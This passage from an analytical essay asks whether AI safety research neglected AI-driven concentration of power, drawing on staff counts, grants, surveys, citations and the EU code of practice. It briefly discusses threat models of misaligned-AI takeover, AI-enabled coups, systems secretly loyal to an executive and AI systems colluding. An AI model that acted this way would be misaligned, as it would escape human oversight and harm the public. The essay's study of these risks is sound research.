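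More surprisingly, the 500 non-technical staff include 15 people at the AI Now Institute and 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies AI's effects on society. AI Now is one of the best-known critics of corporate power over AI, and it is on the ethics side of the quarrel. Someone who wanted to count everybody who studies AI and power could reasonably add both institutes, which changes the ratio a good deal:

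| Who counts as working on power | People | Safety staff for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers on AI-driven concentration | 12 | 92 |
| Anyone working on AI-driven concentration | 36 | 31 |
| The same, plus everyone at AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute | 66 | 17 |

The last row is an overestimate, since not everyone at the two institutes works on power. Power is a small speciality by any of these definitions, with between 1% and 6% as many people as AI safety as a whole.

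More people than those few dozen work on structural risk in general, which also includes research on arms races and international agreements. Non-technical work has also grown faster than technical work. The same compiler estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so the technical side doubled in three years while the non-technical side grew fivefold. Some of that growth may come from a more thorough search, and 75 of the 500 work for two government bodies that didn't exist in 2022, the European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. But non-technical hiring sped up around 2023, the year of the public fight, which suggests that the field wasn't retreating from politics. Most of those 500 people don't work on who will hold power if AI behaves as intended.

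### Grants and calls for proposals

The Future of Life Institute seems to have run the earliest grant programme devoted to the subject. It took applications in 2024, nearly two years before power became prominent in the institute's open letters. According to the institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the programme offered up to $4 million and funded 13 projects, so the average grant was at most about $300,000. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, presumably this one, since it was also worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately.

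Many of the recipients come from outside AI safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, CalMatters and The Markup got money for investigative journalism about how AI companies gain influence. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI are working out when American agencies should let national security affect antitrust cases against AI companies. The call also invited proposals on income redistribution and on AI under public control, which would suit an ethics researcher. But it discouraged projects that dismissed rapid progress in AI or the need for advanced systems to be safe, so an ethicist who regards talk of superintelligence as hype would have had trouble applying.

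More funders followed. Until February 2026, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered funding, introductions and advice to people who wanted to work on power concentration or coups, including those with no relevant expertise. In a reply to Hadshar's post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited people with plans in the area to apply for money to change careers, and hoped ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027.

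The most ambitious call came from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year in twelve areas. One grant at the top of that range would be worth half of the Future of Life Institute's programme. Longview didn't announce a total, so the call's effect on the ratio between safety and power isn't yet known.

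Longview wanted proposals to focus on extreme concentration of power caused by AI, "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". This boundary-work separates power from both AI safety and much of AI ethics. But the twelve areas include mass surveillance, falling wages and new systems of taxation, all of which ethicists and economists already study. Longview distinguishes the areas from existing work mainly by how advanced they assume AI will be. On autonomous weapons, for instance, it was less interested in current disputes about human control than in what much more autonomous systems would do to the chain of command.

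The wording doesn't imply hostility to AI ethics, since a funder with limited money has good reason to avoid paying for what others already support. But it could still have much the same effect as the rivalry. An expert on how employers use software to control workers might read "existing inequalities", conclude that Longview wouldn't be interested in her work, and not apply.

### What researchers say they would prioritise

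*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey that asked researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations which dangers they found most plausible. It went to 135 people, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% of the probability between five scenarios and "other". Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI: the sudden takeover associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the two halves of Christiano's post. The other two were war and deliberate misuse.

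The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The typical respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total, so even in 2020, safety and governance researchers thought that something other than misalignment might well be the cause. They rated their confidence in their answers at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and they disagreed widely.

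The survey by Clarke and colleagues didn't offer power concentration as a choice, so respondents who feared a permanent dictatorship had to put it under misuse or "other". Clarke and colleagues chose the scenarios that were most prominent in earlier discussions, so the omission suggests that power concentration was little discussed. They also classed the structural half of Christiano's post as a story about misaligned AI taking control, which makes it harder to tell how worried respondents were about structural causes.

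By February 2026 attitudes had changed. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk. Asked whether their community should spend more or less on various problems, 43 of the 59 wanted it to spend more or much more on "AI-enabled human takeover", such as a permanent authoritarian state. That problem averaged +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the highest score of any problem, while takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Advocacy and policy were among the fields respondents most wanted to expand, and technical safety research ranked tenth out of 14.

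MacAskill ran a separate poll at the same summit. He asked attendees to rank nine areas by where they would assign one very capable person who could work productively on anything. He combined the rankings with a Borda count, which awards points for each place and adds them up. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth.

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit. A narrow lead among so few people could easily be due to chance. He didn't publish how many put power above misalignment, but if 10 did, that result would be unremarkable, since 16 coin tosses give at least 10 heads about 23% of the time. The poll also can't independently confirm the larger survey, because many of the same people may have answered both.

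The guest list is a bigger problem for both. A commenter complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one set of views, put memos by prominent members about human takeover on the reading list, and presented the results as what leaders in AI safety believe. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent. Even if the commenter's figure is right, a majority of the whole field could still want more work on human takeover. That would be true if 73% of his 30% wanted it and more than about 40% of everyone else did too.

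Another commenter pointed out that people who call themselves AI ethicists are unlikely to go to a summit on existential security. Their likely absence matters less here than it would in a survey of everyone who worries about AI, because the question is whether AI safety neglects power by its own standards.

These answers fit the gap that the hypothesis predicts, since the problem that leaders most want more work on has about 3% as many people as the field. But the answers also depend partly on how few people already work on that problem. Both polls asked where extra effort should go, and someone might send the next recruit to power because only a few dozen people work on it, while still thinking that misaligned AI is the greater danger. Someone who wanted power's share to go from 3% to 5% would also have answered "more".

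Opinions can also change much faster than staff numbers. A researcher with a doctorate in interpretability can quickly decide that coups matter more, but she would need much longer to become an expert on civil–military relations. Some of today's gap may therefore be a delay after a recent change of mind, whatever caused the change. To show that safety researchers were neglecting power in 2020, we would need to know how seriously they took it then. Their median for all deliberate misuse was at most 12.5%, and tyranny was only part of that. Given those beliefs, a small share of the field's time might have been about right.

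*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers a more useful measure of seriousness, one that doesn't depend on current effort. Its experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. If nobody took new precautions, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance and misaligned AI about 17%. With sensible, affordable precautions, the figures fell to 11% and 9%. The two risks are too close to rank, because the margin of error on the 18% estimate is 12% to 25%.

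These experts are a much broader group than the summit's guests. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included professors, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. They also had a broader idea of the risk. The study's definition of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a monopoly in a large industry could easily reach the threshold of a $100 billion loss. Some of them may have been thinking of expensive software rather than the end of democracy, which is what Hadshar would have had in mind.

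Other specialists have similar worries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026) found that respondents' top concerns included disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

Experts from many fields consider concentrated power about as dangerous as misaligned AI, but for each person in AI safety who works on power, roughly 30 work on the field's usual subjects. That would be a serious imbalance if no other field could work on power.

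### People who study power under other names

AI Now's annual reports for 2023 and 2025, *Confronting Tech Power* and *Artificial Power*, both argue that a few companies' control of data, computing power and markets gives them far too much say over everyone else. Yet in the discussion of Hadshar's post, the grantmaker from Coefficient Giving described the area as "virgin territory" and expected the first 50 people in it to have a rough time. 80,000 Hours makes a narrower claim, acknowledging that many people in governments, courts, universities and campaign groups work on concentrated power but saying that very few of them work on the extreme kind that AI could cause.

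The 2025 works depend on older research. *The Intelligence Curse* borrows its central idea from economists and political scientists who study oil states. The argument about coups rests on earlier political science, such as Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which treats a coup as a problem of coordination, in which soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win. If the soldiers are machines with fixed loyalties, that problem largely disappears. Counts of people working on AI and power don't include Singh, and probably shouldn't, but a safety researcher who had never read such work would have to work out much more from scratch.

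Funding for this wider group also goes uncounted. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a single round worth more than four times the Future of Life Institute's programme. The round includes $500,000 for DAIR, Gebru's institute, to help communities gain the power to shape AI, and pays for work on accountability for AI's effects on labour and government. Much of the $18 million is unrelated to extreme concentration of power, but a comparison that covers only safety funders still understates funding for the study of AI and power.

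How much of this work should count depends on the question. In the insurer example, competition lawyers would notice its market share, labour economists would study the layoffs, and AI Now would probably publish a report on its lobbying. They would all be studying its power, and their work might be enough to stop the insurer. But they would mostly compare it with earlier monopolies, which still needed workers and whose governments still needed those workers' taxes. Fewer would ask what happens to elections, strikes and courts when companies no longer need workers and governments no longer need their taxes. Probably a few dozen people work on that question.

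Longview seems to have reached a similar view. It observed that most of its twelve areas already have active research communities, and wanted those communities to take continued progress in AI seriously. If that works, the quickest way to get more people studying extreme concentration of power will be to persuade the lawyers, economists and ethicists who already study ordinary concentrations of power. Safety researchers who have spent the past few years avoiding the AI ethics camp are least likely to know these people.

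## What the neglect cost, and what it may have saved

If neglecting power harmed AI safety, the damage should be identifiable. The four main candidates are bad advice to governments, time spent rediscovering what other fields already knew, official lists of risks that leave power out, and potential allies who never joined. Each raises the question of whether the damage happened and, if so, whether the rivalry with AI ethics contributed to it.

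### Fewer developers, more power

Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she complains that some of the AI safety community's favourite policies put too much faith in control. She borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between "dynamists", who want constant experiment and competition, and "stasists", who want stability and somebody in charge. Toner thinks much of the advice from AI safety has been stasist, though she doesn't think AI safety has to be.

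One of Toner's examples is the "long-unquestioned" assumption that the world is safer with fewer leading AI projects, and perhaps safest with one. People in AI safety like to ask each other for a "theory of victory", a plan in which everything turns out well. Nearly all the plans she has heard involve a single project that builds human-level AI, and people usually leave what happens next to be worked out later. Another is the 2023 campaign to require companies to get a licence before training the most capable models. The paper that introduced the idea offered it as one option among several, but for months people working on existential risk treated it as the standard recommendation.

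There is a serious case for this kind of control. If companies are close to building a system that none of them knows how to align, two can agree to wait more easily than ten, and a regulator can watch two more closely. Each extra developer also adds another chance of a fatal mistake. To use invented figures, if five companies build superhuman AI and each has an independent 2% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%.

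Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the leaders of each company would use its AI to try to seize power. A lone company has no rival that could stop it, so the attempt succeeds. Five companies can watch one another, and only one attempt in 20 succeeds. The chance of a takeover is then 10% with one company and 2.5% with five. With accidents included, the chance of disaster is 11.8% in both cases. A researcher who counted only accidents would have thought five companies nearly five times as dangerous as one.

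Nobody knows the real figures. Racing would probably make each company more careless, which supports the case for a single project. Toner's objection therefore doesn't settle how many developers would be safest, but people who left power out of the calculation were too confident in their answer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) try to account for both dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think a coup is significantly more likely if only one project is at the frontier, and they advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

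It is harder to show that the advice did any damage. Toner calls the push for licensing short-lived. She helped run two workshops on it in August 2023, which concluded that licensing wasn't feasible, at least at that time. Since the advice wasn't followed, it didn't give anyone a monopoly, though it wasted its advocates' time and perhaps some of their credibility.

The belief that a careful project should develop advanced AI first may have had more effect on companies than on laws. Safety advocates were involved in founding three of the leading AI laboratories. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan as saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". But the founders increased the number of leading projects, so a preference for fewer projects can't explain what they did.

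Toner blames a way of thinking that she finds in works such as Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", and doesn't mention AI ethics as a cause. Bostrom imagines an invention so dangerous that civilisation could survive it only with constant surveillance of everyone. Someone could reach that conclusion without being influenced by the rivalry with AI ethics.

Toner also reports that the community has begun to correct itself. People in AI safety had talked about permanent totalitarianism for years, but in her experience they only recently began to treat it as a reason to distrust centralised control. She gives some of the credit to Daniel Kokotajlo, a whistleblower from OpenAI, who was sharing a draft essay on the subject by mid-2024. The Stochastic Parrots authors had complained about the concentration of power at the end of March 2023, before the enthusiasm for licensing had faded. If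 safety researchers would have listened to them without the feud, the rivalry delayed the community by a little over a year on this point. That is a real but small loss, and the assumption behind it is generous, because safety researchers had ignored the same point when their own colleagues made it.

### What the 2025 papers cite

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when researchers in two fields work side by side without engaging with each other, one group can "rediscover" the other's ideas without citing them. The reference lists of two of the main 2025 works on power provide a rough test of this, because they show which earlier research the writers used.

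*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites about 70 works, many of them from political science and economics. They include Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani on states that live off oil, Margaret Levi on how rulers raise taxes, Charles Tilly on war and the growth of European states, and Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on what AI could do to the distribution of income. The paper's argument that a government will care less about its citizens once it no longer needs their taxes draws openly on the example of oil states.

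They cite much less from AI ethics. One item is a 2021 AIES conference paper in which Dominic Leggett argues that corporations already work against human flourishing, though that paper is also about superintelligence. Others deal with AI in recruitment and with the "slow violence" that AI may do to human rights. They cite nothing by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker or the AI Now Institute. The fields they name as able to help with the problem range from economics to anthropology but don't include AI ethics.

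Davidson and colleagues also rely mostly on political science, including research on coups, democratic backsliding and relations between soldiers and governments. They take more from AI ethics, but mainly on auditing, which they want to use to catch AI systems that are secretly loyal to a chief executive. They cite Deborah Raji and colleagues' 2022 AIES proposal for a system of outside audits, a 2024 FAccT paper on how much access auditors need, and a 2014 paper by Christian Sandvig and colleagues on how to catch internet platforms that discriminate. They don't draw on the work of Gebru, Crawford or Whittaker on who controls AI.

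The charge of duplicated work mostly fails for political economy, because these writers read it and cited it. It is also weak for AI ethics. AI Now's reports concern the power that a few companies already have, while Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when institutions stop needing people, so the reports did not make *Gradual Disempowerment* redundant.

The more likely loss is evidence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens will be unable to question machine decisions, and they describe this mostly as a future problem. Wang points out that academics and campaigners warned about automated social services long before generative AI, and mentions Virginia Eubanks's description of a "digital poorhouse". Kulveit and colleagues also want ways to measure how much influence people still have over the state, and suggest tracking how complicated legislation becomes. AI ethics researchers have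 studied for years whether people can appeal against automated decisions. The share of appeals that succeed would be a natural measure of political influence, but Kulveit and colleagues don't propose it.

A reference list is poor evidence of what someone has read, and there are no other lists to compare these two with. An economist writing about AI and tax revenue might not cite Gebru either, even with no quarrel with her. If the rivalry did cause the omissions, a few weeks of reading would repair most of the damage.

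### Power in official lists of risks

Official lists matter more than citations because companies act on them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as a source of "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics, AI safety experts and civil society groups.

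The part of the code that deals with these risks, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains two lists. One gives examples for companies to draw on when they work out what risks their model might pose. It includes discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to democratic processes and economic security, and "concentration of power". The other list is shorter and has four entries:

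- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its summary that companies must always assess these four and are expected to identify any others themselves.

The EU has therefore included power, but in the second tier, along with discrimination and most of the other topics that people associate with AI ethics. Three of the four compulsory risks are standard subjects in AI safety. This arrangement fits the view that the two camps divided the topics between them and that power went to ethics.

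The insurance company that replaces its staff with AI would illustrate the difference between the tiers. The supplier of its AI model has to assess whether the model could help someone build a chemical weapon, however unlikely that seems. The supplier has to assess concentrated power only if it first decides for itself that its model poses such a risk, which would mean concluding that either it or one of its best customers was becoming too powerful.

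Some of this comes from the law rather than from safety researchers. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits this definition badly, because hiring software can discriminate without being advanced. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting mention difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", and say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

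Power concentration fits the description of a systemic risk better. The drafters listed several features that help make a risk systemic, including that it grows with a model's capabilities, that it is hard to reverse, and that a few actors can do disproportionate damage. A seizure of power by whoever controls the best AI would have all three. The law's examples, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 110*, include harm to democratic processes and to economic security. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) had already made the concentration of military, economic or political power its own category. The drafters could probably have made power concentration a fifth compulsory risk.

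They may have had a practical reason not to. Much of the code is about how companies should evaluate their models. Testers can check whether a model gives useful advice about nerve agents, but they can't test a model to find out who will own the economy in ten years. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, made a related complaint about the first draft. Its *EU AI Act* comments warned that putting so much effort into the chosen categories could leave better-evidenced risks short of resources, or in the hands of people who look only at the model and ignore how anyone uses it. A preference for risks that can be measured in a laboratory would have made power a lower priority even if the two camps had got along. AI companies also took part in the consultation, and probably few of them wanted to report on their own power every time they released a model.

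In other cases the decision was plainly political. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This clearly separated safety from ethics, but it was the government's decision, and blaming safety researchers for it would require evidence that they had asked for the change.

### Lost allies

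In spring 2023, some people who wanted an alliance argued that the two camps already shared an opponent. They said a handful of companies were deciding which risks everyone else would run, and nobody could hold those companies to account. If AI was overrated, the companies were using talk of superintelligence to distract people from the harm done by shoddy products, and if it was about to surpass people, they were risking everyone's lives. Either way, they argued, the remedy was to restrain the companies through competition law, liability, copyright suits and limits on computing power. The camps could cooperate on that without agreeing on how dangerous AI would become.

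The supporters of this plan thought that ethicists had been right about corporate power and were better at deflating hype, while safety researchers brought urgency and had developed some techniques that made chatbots less offensive. They also thought the plan could succeed, because much smaller coalitions had delayed solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for at least a decade.

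This argument is more convincing about tactics than about causes. A welfare office that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits with crude software is not an AI company, and a misaligned system would be just as dangerous if an elected parliament had commissioned it. Groups with the same opponents can still want incompatible things, as the dispute about openly available models shows. Some safety researchers also worried that people in a coalition would start to avoid saying true things their allies might find strange. Supporters of a coalition replied that its members could also learn things from their allies.

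The alliance didn't form that spring, but safety researchers' neglect of power was at most part of the reason. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter drew on the Stochastic Parrots paper, whose authors then publicly rebuffed the institute. If this was a lost opportunity, both camps share responsibility for it.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, suggested why outsiders might be suspicious of the AI safety community. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called it "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its own power, whatever its members intend. People in it raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their concerns, recruit students, and try to stop others from releasing research and models. Ngo accepted that nobody achieves anything without some of this, but thought that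 AI safety did more of it than most advocacy groups.

Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they look at who would gain power and resist. Ngo's examples of this resistance included conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, the movement to accelerate open-source AI, and AI ethicists' demands to know "whose values" AI would follow. As a student, Critch had come to resent that question. Ngo treated it as a predictable response to people who appear to be taking charge of the future.

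On this account, safety advocates' behavior caused some of the hostility from AI ethics, and their neglect of the subject of power would have made things worse. People who had studied how groups react to a rival that gains money and influence might have expected trouble. Ngo recommended work that outsiders would see as legitimate, such as informing the public and finding ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also wanted safety advocates to stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome, since that view leads people to try to control everyone else.

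Ngo didn't systematically compare AI safety with other movements, so his claim that it is unusually power-seeking is an informed impression. A later commenter thought Ngo's post had turned out to be nearly irrelevant, arguing that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics also becomes partisan, and that only electoral reform could change this. If so, a more modest AI safety community would have met much the same resistance.

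By 2026 some people in AI safety were looking for allies among the general public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) opens with a March protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Public feeling was on the protesters' side. In an NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But they feared job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance. In another poll in 2025, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

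A network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety could not match the industry's money and influence unless it joined forces with larger groups. He thought people would turn out to protest about jobs, children and data centres. He described these issues as symptoms of a problem that safety advocates already recognised, which was that a few unaccountable executives and investors want enormous power. Even Yudkowsky's institute had turned to public persuasion, and in February he and its president, Nate Soares, met Senator Bernie Sanders.

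This shows that AI safety was short of supporters, but it is much less clear that the field would have had more if its researchers had written about monopoly in 2020. Transformer concedes that there are no hard numbers to show that a broader movement would get laws passed. It blames the field's isolation on a deliberate choice to work out of public view, not on the quarrel with AI ethics. People made that choice partly because they feared that publicity would start a race. The choice is older than the quarrel, as Critch's account also suggests.

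### The case for staying apart

Any estimate of the harm from neglecting power should subtract what safety researchers gained by it, most obviously the work they did on other problems. There were about 600 people in technical AI safety in 2025 and perhaps 36 who worked on AI-driven concentration of power. If every doubling of the people on a problem produces the same amount of progress, the first few recruits matter most. Moving 60 people from technical work to power would then lose technical safety about 0.15 of a doubling and gain the study of power about 1.4. The move would be worth making if a doubling for power were at least about 11% as valuable as a doubling for technical safety.

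On those assumptions, neglecting power did a lot of harm. But they also imply that an expert on the inner workings of language models would be as useful on monopoly as the people who already study it. If the 60 were only a tenth as useful in their new field, they would add the equivalent of six people, and doubling the effort on power would have to be worth about 68% as much as doubling the effort on technical safety to justify the move. Hiring a few competition lawyers would have made more sense. Most safety researchers would probably have rejected the move on those terms, and could have done so without any prejudice against AI ethics.

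Staying apart from AI ethics may also have kept AI safety out of party politics. One reader of Transformer's article liked much of it but feared that its strategy would make the campaign against the AI race a left-wing cause, and so useless under a right-wing administration. The reader thought campaigners could also win over the populist right by talking about mass unemployment in the right's own terms. The worry seems reasonable given the change at Britain's institute, where the government dropped bias from the remit but still wanted work on weapons and cyberattacks. Researchers who had tied their work on bias to their work on those threats might have lost both.

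Distance from AI ethics has not given the field a reputation for neutrality, though. A former Biden official told Politico that people in Silicon Valley regard effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Concern about concentrated power also isn't limited to the left. Ngo came to it through his distrust of government officials.

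The argument for separation that safety advocates seem to feel most strongly is that worrying about extinction is unpopular and the cause needs protecting. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement which tried to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. Popular policies, such as a halt to new data centres, don't necessarily make good law. Leicht thinks that AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. If voters rank extinction last, negotiators can easily give it up. But McCoy's side can conclude from the same polls that a cause with so little support will never get into a law on its own.

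Some people on the ethics side want to keep their distance for much the same reason. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) urged people who care about AI's present harms not to unite under the label of safety. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, based his warning on an episode in American history described by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence", which implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers who might have challenged the police instead helped to modernise them, and on Murakawa's account this led towards mass imprisonment.

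Chen expects something similar to happen with AI. Campaigners who object to constant surveillance and the declining power of workers would end up enforcing a routine of audits, standards and reports that leaves the business model unchanged. The EU code, which appeared 20 months later, gives this prediction some support, because it treats concentration of power as an item for a company to consider while drawing up its own risk assessment.

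Leicht and Chen come from opposite sides, and each fears that a coalition will keep the partner's cause and drop his own. They can't both be right about the same coalition, though it could drop both causes.

Wang is more hopeful about the word "safety" because it is vague. He calls it a boundary object, something that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order put civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under the same heading, and each camp could find its own concerns there. But anyone can use a vague word, and Wang argues that this is how competition with China became a safety issue. He argues that people then lost sight of the possibility that the competition itself could make a catastrophe more likely.

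### When bridging is worthwhile

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridges between the fields, but less sweepingly than their title suggests. They recommend bringing together the fields' research problems, but not their communities or worldviews. Merging the communities might be impossible because their priorities and funders differ. It might also be a mistake, because independent groups can pursue ideas that a merged group would water down. They see some use in ignoring the other field, which spares researchers divisive arguments about values and can protect their funding from political polarisation. They also acknowledge that compromising when the fields' goals are incompatible could weaken AI regulation.

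Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's case for bridging AI safety and AI ethics is strongest where a problem needs knowledge from both, such as when safeguards conflict. Researchers have found that methods for making a language model produce less toxic speech can also bias it against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would miss that bias and record a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study such conflicts systematically and find out who is harmed.

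They accept that dividing the work, with one group handling fairness and the other handling alignment, can help build broad coalitions. But if nobody asks how the pieces fit together, problems that lie between the fields can go unstudied. One likely example in their data is the risk that AI systems that are safe individually will be dangerous together, because they collude or because they share a component and all fail at once. Safety researchers have written that it isn't enough to align systems one at a time, and ethics researchers have written about the shared components. Yet of the 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine the concerns of both, only six deal with this risk. Critch was urging his colleagues to take up a similar problem in 2020.

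The insurance company would also pass their test. A safety researcher could estimate how much of the business AI will soon be able to run, and check whether the software has loyalties that its owner hasn't disclosed. An ethics researcher would know what happens to customers when no human is left to hear their appeals, and to workers who can no longer strike. Neither is likely to know much about competition law, so they would also need a lawyer.
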